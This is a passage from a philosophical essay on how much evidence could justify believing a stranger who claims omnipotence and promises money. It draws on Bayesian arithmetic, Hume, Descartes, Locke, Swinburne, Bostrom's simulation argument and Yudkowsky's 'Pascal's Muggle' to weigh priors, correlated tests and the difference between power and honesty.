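Gunn and colleagues apply the same model to police line-ups. In an experiment with a simulated crime, 52 per cent of witnesses picked out the culprit when he was present. When he was absent, 80 per cent picked somebody, so an innocent suspect in a line-up of six has about a 13 per cent chance of being picked by any given witness. Suppose the suspect is as likely to be guilty as not, and one line-up in 100 is so biased that 90 per cent of witnesses choose him whether or not he is guilty. The probability of guilt then peaks at about 94 per cent with three unanimous witnesses and falls to about 52 per cent with 13. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than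 three.

The Sanhedrin, an ancient Jewish court, had a rule that fits this result. If all 23 judges in a capital case voted to convict, the defendant went free. By the paper's figures, if one trial in 100 is biased, guilt is more than 99.9 per cent probable after a 17 to 6 vote to convict, but only about 59 per cent probable after a unanimous one. The Talmud's explanation, which the paper quotes, is different. The court had to put off sentencing until the next day in the hope of finding new points for the defence. Because judges talk to each other, the exact percentages mean little.

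Confidence falls in these models because honest evidence is usually imperfect. Witnesses to a guilty man's crime should sometimes fail to recognise him. But an almighty being would pass every test the woman set, so another pass could never count against the stranger. If the tests shared a weakness, another pass would at worst be worthless as evidence. If her evidence were instead the reports of 13 hurried passers-by, perfect agreement on every detail ought to worry her.

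The paper's last example is a cryptographic system that relies on large prime numbers, where an attacker may supply a number that is not prime. Each round of a standard check, the Rabin-Miller test, misses such a number at most a quarter of the time, so 64 rounds should leave a chance of error of no more than 2⁻¹²⁸. But a memory fault can change one bit of the program and make it accept every number. Gunn and colleagues estimate the chance of this at 2.6 × 10⁻¹³ over a month. After about 21 rounds, the memory is a more likely source of error than the test, and the other 43 rounds reduce the overall chance of error very little. Memory that corrects its own errors helps far more. A second computer would too, since the chance that two machines with unrelated faults both fail this way is only about 7 × 10⁻²⁶.

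### Choosing tests that fail separately

The woman's equivalent of a second computer is a test that would expose the frauds her earlier tests missed. The odds of 1,000,000 to 1 against the stranger might consist of 900,000 for hidden equipment and 100,000 for a drug or illness that has disturbed her senses. She picks another street at random, and he lifts a car there too. If only one set of equipment in 100 could work on a street chosen that way, the 900,000 falls to 9,000. The 100,000 doesn't change, because she could hallucinate on any street, so the odds against him are now 109,000 to 1.

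A second random street would reduce the 9,000 to 90 but leave the total at about 100,000 to 1. She would do better to have a friend watch at the first street and write an account before the two of them spoke. If only one disturbance in 100 would also make her imagine the friend's report, the 100,000 falls to 1,000 and the total to 10,000 to 1.

Extra witnesses are most useful when they can see things the others can't. In Ahmed's example, another 500 people in the cells would add little, but someone underneath the tank could look for a hidden platform, and someone who had helped to build the stage would know whether it had one. Instruments help for the same reason. Drunkenness or eagerness to believe would not affect the reading on a set of scales under the car, though the woman should bring her own scales in case any provided for her were rigged.

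She should also choose the tests herself, preferably by rolling dice at the last moment. A fraud who chooses the tests will pick feats he can fake, so he will pass almost as reliably as a genuine being, and the likelihood ratio will be close to 1. Ahmed's prophet named the stage and the hour in advance, which gave him time to prepare.

The stage magician James Randi, and later his foundation, offered a prize for a paranormal feat performed under proper observing conditions. According to Internet Infidels, a site that argues against religious belief, nobody passed even the preliminary test between 1964 and 2015. This is some evidence that frauds and self-deceived people rarely pass controlled tests, and a pass would mean little if they often did. The failures do not prove that no one has paranormal powers.

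Hume thought that if writers in every language agreed that the whole earth had been dark for eight days from 1 January 1600, and travellers brought back the same story from everywhere, philosophers should accept it as certain. He would not have believed that Queen Elizabeth had risen from the dead, even on the word of her doctors, the whole court and Parliament, because he considered human knavery and folly a likelier explanation. Conspirators at court could have kept a faked death secret, but they could not have darkened the sky over every country. The stranger would be much harder to dismiss if he did something on that scale at a time the woman chose, although a being with real powers could do so and still be lying about his offer.

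## What a display of power leaves unproved

Suppose the stranger has darkened the sky over every country, at an hour the woman picked by rolling dice. She can mostly rule out hidden cranes and accomplices. He has real power, but she still has to work out what else she has learned about him.

His claim is that he is all-powerful and that she should do as he asks. It has four parts:

- He has great power, enough to do what she has seen.
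- His power has no limit.
- He is honest, in the sense that he says what he believes.
- He is reliable about the offer: he will hand over the million dollars, and he has not kept quiet about some way in which taking it would harm her.

A feat is direct evidence only of great power. An almighty being might lie for amusement and be less trustworthy than a weaker one that keeps every promise. Even an honest being might promise the money and change its mind overnight.

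Whether the stranger is all-powerful hardly matters for this offer, because anyone who can lift cars by wishing could earn a million dollars fairly quickly. The claim of unlimited power matters mainly as evidence of the stranger's honesty, since a being that lies about its power may also lie about money.

### Finite feats

Every feat that anyone can watch is finite. If a being lifts a car, that observation is equally likely whether the being is almighty or can lift nothing heavier, so the likelihood ratio between the two is 1. A commenter made this point on *On P.Z. Myers on evidence for a god* (2010), a blog post by the biologist Jerry Coyne. Coyne imagined an experiment in which sick people recovered only after Christian prayers. The commenter replied that the number of recoveries would be finite, so they would not require infinite power. Proving omnipotence would mean testing every possible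 task, although one failure could disprove it. Another commenter answered that this was the ordinary problem of induction, since no amount of evidence makes any general claim absolutely certain.

The second reader has a point, because bigger feats do rule out weaker beings. Taking it for granted that the stranger has some real power, let u be the prior probability that his power is unlimited. Let T(n) be the prior probability that it is finite but sufficient for a feat of size n. If every being strong enough would perform the feat on request, then

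P(unlimited | feat of size n) = u / (u + T(n)).

Suppose that u is 1 per cent, and that each tenfold increase in power halves the probability that a finite being has that much. After a feat ten such steps up the scale, T(n) is about 0.1 per cent and the probability of unlimited power is about 91 per cent. A finite being with exactly enough power for the feat remains possible, but all the finite beings that could perform it now have a combined probability of only about 9 per cent.

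This fails because a bigger display doesn't always take more power. A being that controls only the woman's eyes, memory and instruments can make her see a galaxy move without moving one. If the prior probability of a finite being of that kind is 5 per cent, T(n) never falls below 0.05, so her credence in unlimited power can't rise above 0.01/(0.01 + 0.05), or one in six, whatever she sees.

### Whether unlimited power is the simpler hypothesis

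The philosopher Richard Swinburne would say that 1 per cent is too low a starting point. In *God as the Simplest Explanation of the Universe* (2010), he argues that when two hypotheses explain the evidence equally well, the simpler one is more probable. A simpler hypothesis has fewer things, fewer properties and concepts that are easier to grasp. "All" and "no limit" are easier to grasp than any particular large number, so a person with unlimited power is simpler than one with some exact, enormous amount. He compares this to preferring a law of gravity that uses the square of the distance over one with an exponent of 2.00000000001. Swinburne is writing about the cause of the universe, but his reasoning would also favour the stranger's claim to unlimited power over a more modest claim.

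Miller (2015), in *Is theism a simple hypothesis?*, reviews the objections, including that a person can understand a gigantic number without understanding infinity, so infinity isn't obviously the simpler idea. Swinburne replies that infinite power means zero limits, and that anyone who understands whole numbers understands zero. Miller finds this unsatisfactory because probabilities can depend on the choice of scale. If a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 1 cm, and all side lengths are equally likely, half the cubes have sides shorter than 0.5 cm. If all face areas are equally likely instead, only a quarter do. Swinburne's answer similarly depends on measuring a being's limits instead of its power, and power seems the more natural measure.

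Miller nevertheless thinks Swinburne's conclusion is right, because scientists prefer laws that hold universally to laws that hold only up to some huge number. The curve y = 1/x rises without limit as x approaches zero. A version that departed from this curve at some great height would need a much more complicated formula.

Mark Wynn's objection, which Miller also describes, is harder to answer. A being could fall short of having every power in endlessly many ways, and each is an alternative to the single hypothesis that its power is unlimited. Even if unlimited power were 1,000 times more probable than any particular finite level, a million equally probable finite levels would together be 1,000 times more probable than unlimited power.

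People trust scientific laws even though a law could break down in endlessly many places, so a defender could reply that the same counting would count against every law. But people mostly trust a law to hold in the next case. They were right to trust Newton's law of gravity in this way for two centuries, even though it turned out to be slightly wrong about Mercury's orbit. The woman can likewise expect the next car to go up without concluding that nothing could ever defeat the stranger.

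Philosophers disagree about what simplicity is. *Swinburne on the Simplicity of Theism* (Langtry 2011) mentions Elliott Sober's proposal that the simplest hypothesis is the one that needs the least extra information to answer a person's questions. Swinburne dismisses that kind of simplicity as irrelevant to truth.

Swinburne also derives goodness from power, which would help the stranger much more. An omnipotent being must know what it can choose, and according to Swinburne this includes knowing all the necessary moral truths. A perfectly free being, as he defines it, has no irrational desires. Since believing an act to be good gives a person some desire to do it, a being that is both omnipotent and perfectly free will always do what is best, or something as good as any alternative. One of his examples of a moral truth is that people ought to keep their promises, so such a being would presumably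 keep its own.

Even if this is correct, it requires perfect freedom as well as power, and a floating car is no evidence of perfect freedom. An almighty being that liked tricking people would put on the same display. Swinburne can reply only that such a being is a more complicated hypothesis. His own God is not quite unlimited either, because he holds that a perfectly free being cannot know all its own future choices. *Richard Swinburne's argument to the simplicity of God via the infinite* (Gwiazda, 2009) argues that this restriction is a problem for the appeal to infinity.

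### Aliens mistaken for gods

Coyne wrote his post during an argument with another biologist, P. Z. Myers, who had said no evidence could convince him that a god exists. Myers thought the idea of God was too vague to test. He said a 900-foot Jesus would match no existing religion and would only be one more of the many things science has yet to explain.

In *Can there be evidence for God?* (2010), Coyne challenged Myers with a story. A being who calls himself Jesus descends with angels onto Myers's campus, turns Myers's arms into tentacles and back again, and then heals a group of amputees at the Mayo Clinic. Sceptical witnesses and cameras are present throughout. Coyne would provisionally accept that this was a god, because he would find a trick on that scale harder to believe.

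Coyne's readers asked why it couldn't be aliens. Several cited the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, who wrote that people cannot tell a sufficiently advanced technology from magic. One reader thought this settled the matter in Myers's favour, because beings with limited powers and good equipment could always account for what people saw. Another replied that a hypothesis no evidence could refute was worthless. Coyne answered that aliens would have to work through understandable natural mechanisms, and that if they didn't, they would be "equivalent to gods". But one reader pointed out that, by that standard, modern people would count as gods to cave dwellers.

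The complaint that aliens can explain anything is fair against the hypothesis that "some alien or other" is responsible. That hypothesis spreads its probability over countless possible displays, so it makes the observed one very improbable. The complaint has much less force against the hypothesis of an alien who wants to pass for Jesus, because that alien would produce the same display as Jesus. These Jesus and alien hypotheses can be told apart only by how probable each was beforehand.

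Coyne and Myers were partly arguing about different things. Coyne defines God as a non-material being who is omnipotent, omniscient and good. The events in his story would be excellent evidence of great power, and someone who refused to raise their credence in that at all would be mistakenly starting from zero. They would also be some evidence of good will, because healing people is kind, though a being that wanted to win people's trust might do the same. Myers's supporters were right that the events would not establish omnipotence.

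The philosopher A. C. Grayling confirmed to Coyne in *The evidence for god* (2011) that he agreed with Myers that no evidence could persuade him. That position makes sense if, as one of Coyne's readers thought, an omnipotent god is a contradiction, like a flat triangle whose angles add up to 360 degrees. But that contradiction would not explain what had just happened at the Mayo Clinic.

In *Religion's Claim to be Non-Disprovable*, Eliezer Yudkowsky similarly argues that a thundering voice from Mount Sinai would be strong evidence of a superhumanly powerful being, but wouldn't show that the being was God or meant well, since the voice might come from alien teenagers.

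### Tests of power cannot detect a powerful liar

The woman's calculation has so far not included a powerful deceiver. Here that hypothesis gets a prior of 10⁻¹¹, which is illustrative like the other numbers. This is ten times the prior of the genuine hypothesis, because it covers so many kinds of liar. Ordinary deception keeps its prior of 10⁻⁶. As in the most favourable case for repeated tests, each test independently catches 99 ordinary frauds in 100, and any being with real power passes. The table shows how the probability divides among these three explanations.

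| Tests passed | Ordinary deception | Powerful deceiver | Genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.999% | 0.001% | 0.0001% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 9.0% | 0.9% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 83.3% | 8.3% |
| 4 | 0.1% | 90.8% | 9.1% |
| 10 | almost 0% | 90.9% | 9.1% |

When ordinary deception was the only alternative, four passed tests made her 99 per cent sure that the stranger was genuine. Now her credence levels off at about 9 per cent. The tests have ruled out the ordinary frauds, but the odds are still 10 to 1 in favour of the powerful deceiver over the genuine being, as they were before she met him. They would change only if she saw something that one of the two was more likely to do than the other.

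Greater power also makes such evidence harder to find. A con man may be able to rig a street, but a being that controls the friend's report, the scales, the dice and the woman's memory can also rig any test of its honesty. This matters even if powerful beings are no more inclined to lie than weak ones, because the more a being controls what she observes, the harder it is for her to tell an honest one from a dishonest one.

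### Descartes and the perfect being

René Descartes took this worry to an extreme in his *Meditations* (1641). He imagined a supremely powerful and cunning demon who did everything he could to deceive him, so that the sky, the earth and his own body might be illusions. The philosopher Peter Slezak has compared this demon with the predictor in Newcomb's problem. Descartes argued that a perfect God exists and would not deceive him. He thought the ability to deceive may be a sign of power, but the wish to deceive comes from malice or weakness, which a perfect being lacks.

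The argument has a well-known difficulty, which Antoine Arnauld raised at the time. Descartes relies on his own clear reasoning to prove that God exists, and relies on God to guarantee that this reasoning is sound. Even if the proof works, it doesn't show that the stranger is honest, because Descartes infers God's honesty from God's perfection, not from a display of power. To use the argument, the woman would first have to know that the stranger was perfect, which is much more doubtful than his strength.

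Thomas Hobbes objected to Descartes that deceiving someone is not always wrong, since doctors deceive patients for their health and parents deceive children for their own good. Wielenberg (2010), in *Sceptical theism and divine lies*, calls Descartes's reply disappointing because Descartes merely asserts that it is contradictory for God to intend to deceive.

### Locke's contest of miracles

John Locke thought a messenger's miracles could show whether to believe his claim that God sent him. In *A Discourse of Miracles*, written in 1701 or 1702, Locke admits that nobody knows the limits of what angels and other created beings can do, so nobody can be certain that a given wonder requires God. He proposes looking instead for "the marks of a greater power than appears in opposition to it".

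Locke's main example is the contest between Moses and the Egyptian sorcerers. Both sides produced serpents, blood and frogs, and if the contest had ended there, the spectators could not have told which side God had sent. But Moses's serpent ate the others, and he produced lice, which the sorcerers could not do. Locke thinks this made the decision easy, because God is stronger than any rival and too honourable and good to let an impostor outdo his messenger. He therefore accepts a messenger's miracle as long as no opponent performs a greater one.

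Locke avoids the argument from finite feats because he needs only to compare two displays. But the comparison is evidence of truth only because he already assumes an almighty, good God who would step in to protect his message. Someone who grants all that has a strong reason to believe the winner, while anyone else learns only which side was stronger or trying harder. Nobody has opposed the stranger on the street, but that would support his claim only if God could be expected to contradict every impostor, even one asking for $100.

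In *Locke and Hume on competing miracles*, Rockwood (2022) defends Locke against Hume's argument that the miracles of rival religions undermine one another. On this defence, if Christianity is true, God will make sure that the evidence for it is greater than the evidence for its rivals. This claim again depends on what God would want.

Locke also argues that no miracle can support a message that conflicts with morality or with what reason already shows about God, because people would then be unable to tell revelation from "diabolical imposture". He doesn't expect God to send a messenger with unimportant news either. By that standard, the stranger's request for $100 would fail whatever he lifted. One of Coyne's readers similarly said he would gladly accept new limbs from a space Jesus, but would send him away if this visitor started ordering people to kill.

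### Whether a good being might lie

Locke and Descartes both assume that a good God would have no adequate reason to deceive people. Wielenberg argues that sceptical theists are not entitled to this assumption. They answer the problem of evil by saying that God may have reasons beyond human understanding for permitting some terrible suffering, so people who can see no good reason for it cannot conclude that there is none. But if people cannot rule out a hidden reason for permitting suffering, they also seem unable to rule out a hidden reason for telling them something false. Sceptical theists must therefore give up their answer to the problem of evil or admit that they cannot know a thing merely because God has said it.

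Segal (2011), in *Sceptical theism and divine truths*, replies that the argument about lying is less plausible than the argument about evil, so sceptical theists can reject it and keep the other. Justin McBrayer and Philip Swenson accept that God might lie, but maintain that he would tell the truth if other things were equal. According to *Wielenberg's Divine Lies, and McBrayer and Swenson's response* (2013), they think sceptical theism rules out only judgements that take everything into account. But a person deciding whether to believe a particular statement has to know whether other things are equal in that case. *Sceptical theism and a lying God* has since defended Wielenberg against both replies and added two new arguments of the same kind.

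Someone who isn't a sceptical theist can accept that a good being might occasionally lie and still think it unlikely. If the woman knew the stranger was perfectly good, she could reasonably put the chance of a benevolent lie about $100 quite low, but her larger problem is that she doesn't know whether he is good.

### A being that runs the world as a simulation

The idea that we live in a computer simulation is a modern, more respectable counterpart to Descartes's demon. In *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?*, Nick Bostrom (2003) argues that at least one of three things is true: almost all civilisations like ours die out before they can simulate their ancestors in detail, almost none of those that could do so choose to, or we almost certainly live in such a simulation. He compares the simulators to gods, because they could break the physical laws of the simulated world and watch everything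 in it. If a simulated person noticed an error, the simulators could edit that person's brain or go back a few seconds and run the events again.

A simulator could pass every test the woman has considered. An independent witness wouldn't help her, because the simulator would control that witness too. Yet the simulator's power might be limited in its own world, where it could be an ordinary employee with a manager and a fixed budget. Bostrom notes that simulators could themselves live in a simulation, so one of them might sincerely claim unlimited power and be wrong.

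David Chalmers argues in *Reality+* (2022) that tables and cars in a simulation would be real things made of digital information, and that most everyday beliefs about them would be true. On his view, the woman would be right that the car rose, even if a programmer had raised it by changing a few numbers. But his argument doesn't show that she can trust the promise, because a real programmer can break a promise about real money. Chalmers also doesn't think that creating a world and controlling it completely would make a simulator worthy of worship.

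No observation could count against a simulator that would produce exactly that observation, but this is not a reason to believe in one.

### What could be evidence of honesty

The woman needs evidence that a truthful being would be more likely to produce than a liar, such as a record of kept promises. After the tests of power, the odds were 10 to 1 that the stranger was a powerful deceiver. Nine of those ten parts might be careless liars, who break half their promises at random, and the other part patient liars, who keep every small promise until the stakes are high enough. If the stranger keeps ten small promises, the nine parts shrink to about 0.009 and the odds become almost even. Further small promises will not improve them, because the patient liar keeps those as well. Confidence tricksters have long used this method, letting their victims win a little at first. A being that could alter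 her memory could also give her false memories of kept promises.

She could ask what the stranger would gain by lying. An ordinary fraud gains $100. A being that can lift cars has little use for the money, so the request is a reason to suspect ordinary fraud. If nine in ten frauds would ask for cash and only one in 1,000 powerful beings would, the request multiplies the odds in favour of fraud by 900. It is much weaker evidence about whether a powerful being is honest, since neither an honest nor a dishonest one needs the $100. The dishonest one may want obedience and be starting with something small. Almost everything she knows about motives also comes from human beings, and she has no reason to assume that the stranger wants what they want.

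People often show that they mean what they say by agreeing to lose something if it turns out to be false. The stranger could leave a million dollars with a lawyer of her choosing, who would pay her if he failed to. Few ordinary frauds have a million dollars to risk. But a being that can create money at will would lose nothing by leaving some with a lawyer, and an almighty one could undo any loss. Risking a loss is evidence of honesty only if the loss would be harder for a liar to bear than for a truthful being, so it is most useful against the least powerful frauds.

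She could also suggest that he take his $100 out of the million. An ordinary fraud would have to refuse, because he has no million to take it from. A truthful being might refuse too, perhaps to test her trust, but a refusal should still make her less confident that he is genuine. If he agreed and the money arrived, she would no longer need to wonder whether he would pay, but she still wouldn't know why he wanted her to have the money.

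## How improbable such a being should be before any evidence

The woman began all her calculations with a prior of 10⁻¹² for a genuine almighty being. With a prior of 10⁻⁹, she would have been about 9 per cent sure that the stranger was genuine after the floating car, instead of 0.01 per cent. People have proposed several methods for choosing a prior, and these methods give enormously different answers. One gives some claims a prior so low that nothing a human being could experience would overcome it.

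### Which powers would break known physics

Predicting people's choices need not break any physical law. A waiter can often guess a regular customer's order, and a being that had studied the customer's brain in detail would presumably do much better. But if the customer let a Geiger counter decide between tea and coffee, standard quantum mechanics implies that nobody could reliably predict the order. So a being that is right 99 times in 100 about ordinary choices is compatible with known physics, but one that is right however people choose probably isn't.

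Changing the past is a much stranger power. If a being claimed that the woman's choice today would affect what somebody put in a box yesterday, it would be claiming backward causation, which no experiment has established. Some solutions of Einstein's equations contain loops in time, but nobody has found such a loop in nature. A predictor doesn't need backward causation, because the state of the woman's brain yesterday could be a cause of both the prediction and her choice.

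Lifting a 1,500 kg car by three metres takes about 44,000 joules, which a three-kilowatt kettle uses in 15 seconds. A strong enough electromagnet could do it without touching the car, but known physics offers no way for a wish to exert a force on it. Moving a galaxy would be harder still. Light from Andromeda takes about 2.5 million years to reach Earth, so a being that made it visibly jump tonight must have moved it 2.5 million years ago or tampered with the light on its way here.

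*Conceptual and Procedural Flaws in Certain So-Called ESP Experiments*, a page on a University of Texas website, uses an imaginary "ESP machine" to question how one device could read minds, move objects, foretell the future and find hidden bodies. It concludes that the claims made for extrasensory perception are inconsistent with any real physical basis. This is too strong, since a person might have several unrelated powers. But each power that needs its own mechanism is one more thing that has to be true, so a long list of powers should lower the prior probability. A believer could answer that an almighty being has only one power, which is to bring about whatever it wants.

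A conflict with physics should greatly lower the prior probability of such a being, because the known laws have passed so many tests. It should not lower it to zero, because the scholars who dismissed meteorites also thought mechanics supported their view, and a being that simulated our world could suspend our physical laws without breaking the laws of its own world.

### The complexity penalty

Having one unlimited power seemed simple in Swinburne's argument, but simplicity can also be measured by how much information it takes to specify a hypothesis. The complexity penalty halves a hypothesis's prior for each extra bit, a single one or zero, needed to specify it. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, strings of 20 bits. If each describes a different possible world, at most one description can be true, so their priors can't average more than about one in a million.

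A hypothesis with a 20-bit penalty needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about a million to one to reach roughly even odds. In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), an essay on priors for outlandish claims, Yudkowsky points out that watching 20 coin flips provides that much evidence about their sequence. Xu's introduction provided similarly strong evidence about his name.

Thor is a more complicated explanation of lightning than Maxwell's equations, if complexity is measured by the length of the program needed to simulate each. As Yudkowsky argues, a program that simulated Thor would have to specify a complete mind, so it would be longer than one that simulated the equations. Maxwell's equations take years to learn, but "Thor makes the lightning" is a short sentence only because everyone who hears it already knows what a person is.

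An ordinary stranger also has a complicated mind, but believing in him takes very little evidence. He is a product of laws and a history that the woman already accepts, so she needs only the information that picks him out from everyone else. An almighty being that has always existed has no such history, so the hypothesis has to specify its mind in full. A simulator might require less information. If the universe above ours has simple laws that produce programmers, as ours produced people, the hypothesis has to specify those laws and enough detail to pick out this programmer and explain why he wants $100.

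All of this is hard to turn into a number. The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, and in a language with a built-in command for "almighty person" the genuine hypothesis would be short. Changing languages alters every length by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be larger than the length of the hypothesis itself. The woman's 10⁻¹² corresponds to about 40 bits, or five letters of ordinary computer text. If specifying an almighty mind took a page of text, about 16,000 bits, the prior would be around 10⁻⁴⁸⁰⁰. Someone who shares Swinburne's idea of simplicity would reject the comparison with a program.

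### The leverage penalty

A complexity penalty cannot offset every promise, because a short description can name a gigantic number. If a stranger offers to save a googol (10¹⁰⁰) lives, a penalty of 332 bits cancels the number, since 2⁻³³² is about 10⁻¹⁰⁰. (Nick Bostrom's mugger offers only 10¹⁸ days of happiness.) But an offer to save a googolplex lives, which is 10 to the power of a googol, would need a penalty of more than a googol bits, even though a few words can define the number.

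The leverage penalty gives a lower prior to hypotheses in which one person decides the fate of very many others, and the prior falls in proportion to their number. Yudkowsky takes the reasoning from the economist Robin Hanson. Suppose that X people exist and that one decision settles what happens to all of them. Only one of them can be the person who makes it, so someone who doesn't yet know which of them she is should put her chance of being that person at 1 in X. Yudkowsky allows for ten people sharing the responsibility, and for each person's fate depending on up to ten such decisions. The chance is then at most 100/X, which still falls in proportion as X grows.

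Some readers of the essay thought it was cheating to lower a probability because the stakes would otherwise lead to absurd advice, since a probability is supposed to describe the world. Hanson's reasoning offers an answer to this objection because it depends on the number of people, not on the value of their lives. But if the penalty belongs to the person making the decision, it is unclear what the other people in the street, who have no decision to make, should believe. It would be odd if they could confidently expect the stranger to save a googolplex lives while the person he was talking to could not.

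One reader suggested a lottery comparison, which also works with smaller numbers. In a country of a billion people, one person has won, and an official will visit her. Pranksters dressed as officials visit one person in every 10,000. That makes 100,000 false visits and one real one, so anyone visited by a man in uniform should put the odds that he is a prankster at 100,000 to 1. Neighbours who see the visit should give the same odds. With ten billion people and only one winner, the odds would be a million to one.

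So the leverage penalty can be understood as a way of counting deceptions. In a universe with a googolplex inhabitants, a vast number will hallucinate an offer like this one or fall for a fake, and very few can receive a real one. This argument assumes that the number of false offers grows with the population. It matters little for the woman's original choice, because the stranger promised a million dollars to her alone.

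### A prior that no experience could overcome

In *Pascal's Muggle*, a shabby stranger claims to run the world as a computer simulation. He offers to save a googolplex lives for five dollars. The person he stops refuses, because she puts her chance of affecting so many people at about one in a googolplex. (A Muggle, in the Harry Potter books, is someone without magic.)

The stranger's clothes turn into black robes with tiny galaxies in them. The sky splits open, edged with blue fire, and people in the next street start screaming. She still refuses. She is now willing to believe that he runs the simulation, but not that he will save a googolplex people.

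Her arithmetic is correct. Overcoming a prior of one in a googolplex takes about 3 × 10¹⁰⁰ bits of evidence. Yudkowsky puts the input from the eyes, after some processing, at roughly a million bits a second, which comes to about 3 × 10¹⁵ bits over a century. Even those bits couldn't all count in the stranger's favour, because the chance that all her neurons had rearranged themselves by accident and faked the experience would still be greater than one in a googolplex.

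Her rule would also damage ordinary science. A few days later, a colleague shows her simple equations that explain dark energy and fit all the telescope data. If they are right, humanity's descendants could use dark energy to create a googolplex people, and people alive today could prevent this by destroying themselves. Under her rule, she has to reject the equations, however well they fit.

Yudkowsky thinks much smaller penalties are harmless. Suppose that about 10¹¹ humans have ever lived, and that they will settle what happens to 10⁸⁰ centuries of future life. Allowing for ten such decisions in each case, the prior for being in their position is

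10¹¹ × 10 / 10⁸⁰ = 10⁻⁶⁸.

That needs only about 226 bits of evidence. He argues that looking around a room can supply them if experiences like ours are as rare in the universe as they seem.

The proviso matters because a bit of sensory data isn't necessarily a bit of evidence. Even a megabit from the eyes doesn't help decide between two hypotheses that predict it equally well. When the woman watched the car for a minute, her eyes sent her brain tens of millions of bits. But the sight was only 100 times more probable if an almighty being was responsible than if a fraud was, so it provided less than seven bits of evidence for the being over the fraud.

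### Paying without believing

Yudkowsky also describes someone who accepts the leverage penalty and pays all the same. Let N be the number of lives on offer, and let her prior be 1/N. That morning she would have given less than one chance in a billion to seeing the sky split open, while a genuine simulator might well have opened it. The display therefore multiplies her credence by about a billion, and the expected number of lives saved is

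N × (10⁹ / N) = 10⁹.

The size of the promise cancels out, so she would value the offer just as highly if he had named a bigger number. Only better evidence could make her value it more. This is much less stubborn than refusing whatever happens, but Yudkowsky still finds it suspiciously clever, because she hands over the money while saying that the stranger is almost certainly lying.

It also makes unsupported promises too attractive. Before the sky opens, the same calculation gives one expected life for five dollars, so paying a stranger on his word alone would be a bargain. Worse, the stranger could make infinitely many different offers, each worth one expected life, for an infinite total. Yudkowsky therefore wants a complexity penalty as well. If each offer's prior is 1/N times a complexity factor, multiplying by the N lives at stake leaves only the complexity factors, which add up to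 at most 1.

Suppose the stranger with the car had offered to save N lives for the woman's $100, and she multiplied her initial probability of 10⁻¹² by 1/N. Seeing the car float would raise the result by a factor of about 10⁸, as before. The offer would then be worth about 10⁻⁴ expected lives whatever N was, or a million dollars per expected life. She could save far more expected lives by giving the $100 to an ordinary health charity.

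### The chance that the reasoning is wrong

A prior of 10⁻⁴⁸⁰⁰, or even 10⁻¹², is the conclusion of an argument, and arguments can contain mistakes. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, developed this point for scientific reports on catastrophes. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the report's argument is sound. A report gives only P(X | A), but the reader wants

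P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report gives the risk of a catastrophe as one in a billion, but its argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one in 1,000 chance of happening. The chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is then one in a million, so the total risk is about a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe did happen, the argument would almost certainly have been flawed.

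One chance in 1,000 is not a pessimistic figure. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Physicists who understood the general theory well predicted that the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 would yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had left out the effect of one form of lithium. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, before anyone knew that radioactivity was heating it.

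Mistakes like these limit how much anyone can learn from an extremely small estimate. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, would cause a black-hole disaster. If even one such argument in 10,000 has a serious flaw, the remaining risk depends almost entirely on how likely a disaster is when the argument is flawed. The way to lower that risk is to find further, independent arguments, and Ord and colleagues credit a safety analysis that Mangano co-wrote with providing three.

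They also apply the method to their own argument. Even if it had a 90 per cent chance of being wrong, a reader who had raised an estimate from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁶ because of it should still settle on about 10⁻⁷.

The stranger could make the same case. The woman might admit a 1 in 1,000 chance that her reasons for a prior of 10⁻¹² are badly mistaken. If a genuine being would have a probability of one in a million in that case, her prior should be about 10⁻⁹. With that prior, she would have been 9 per cent sure after the car went up.

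Yudkowsky's mugger takes this further by asking whether a person with an error-prone brain could really make N statements and be wrong only about once. Yudkowsky admits that he couldn't, but he still won't raise the probability of the mugger's claim. If fallibility justified a higher probability for every claim that anyone might make, the probabilities of incompatible claims would add up to more than 1. For example, the stranger might be the only almighty being and want exactly $100, or exactly $101, and so on up to $1 trillion. If each of these claims had a prior of one in a million, the priors would add up to about a million.

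The philosopher David Thorstad (2025) makes a similar point about predictions for the far future in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*. For example, he would give a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to the hypothesis that everybody in the future will be tied up and made to listen to Christmas carols. Countless claims of this kind contradict one another, so most of them must be extremely improbable. Richard Yetter-Chappell, whose work Thorstad was criticising, replied that people disagree about which claims are outlandish, and that nobody is entitled to treat their own priors as the default.

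Both sides have a point. Their disagreement is over one term in the formula, P(X | not A), the probability of this particular claim if the argument against it fails. Ord and colleagues were concerned with one outcome, the destruction of the Earth, which could come about in many ways. If the woman's reasons for doubting extraordinary beings are wrong, the extra probability must be shared among weak beings and strong ones, liars and honest ones, and beings with all sorts of interest in her money. Her fallibility is therefore a good reason to raise her credence that some such being exists, but a much weaker reason to raise her credence that this man is almighty and will pay her in the morning.

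### Working backwards from imagined evidence

Few people can tell whether their credence in something is 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻¹². The statistician I. J. Good proposed that people estimate such a credence by imagining how much evidence would leave them undecided. Jaynes demonstrates the method in *Extrasensory perception*, the section of his textbook before the one on Mrs Stewart. In his example, a Mr Smith says he has extrasensory perception and tries to guess numbers from one to ten that somebody has written down.

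A man with perfect powers will get every number right. If he is only guessing, he will be right one time in ten, so each correct answer multiplies the odds that he has the powers by ten. Jaynes measures odds in decibels, where every ten decibels is a factor of ten. He puts his own prior at −100 decibels, or odds of 1 to 10¹⁰. Ten correct answers in a row would make those odds even. The woman, whose prior is 10⁻¹², would be undecided after twelve if the only possibilities were a genuine being and luck.

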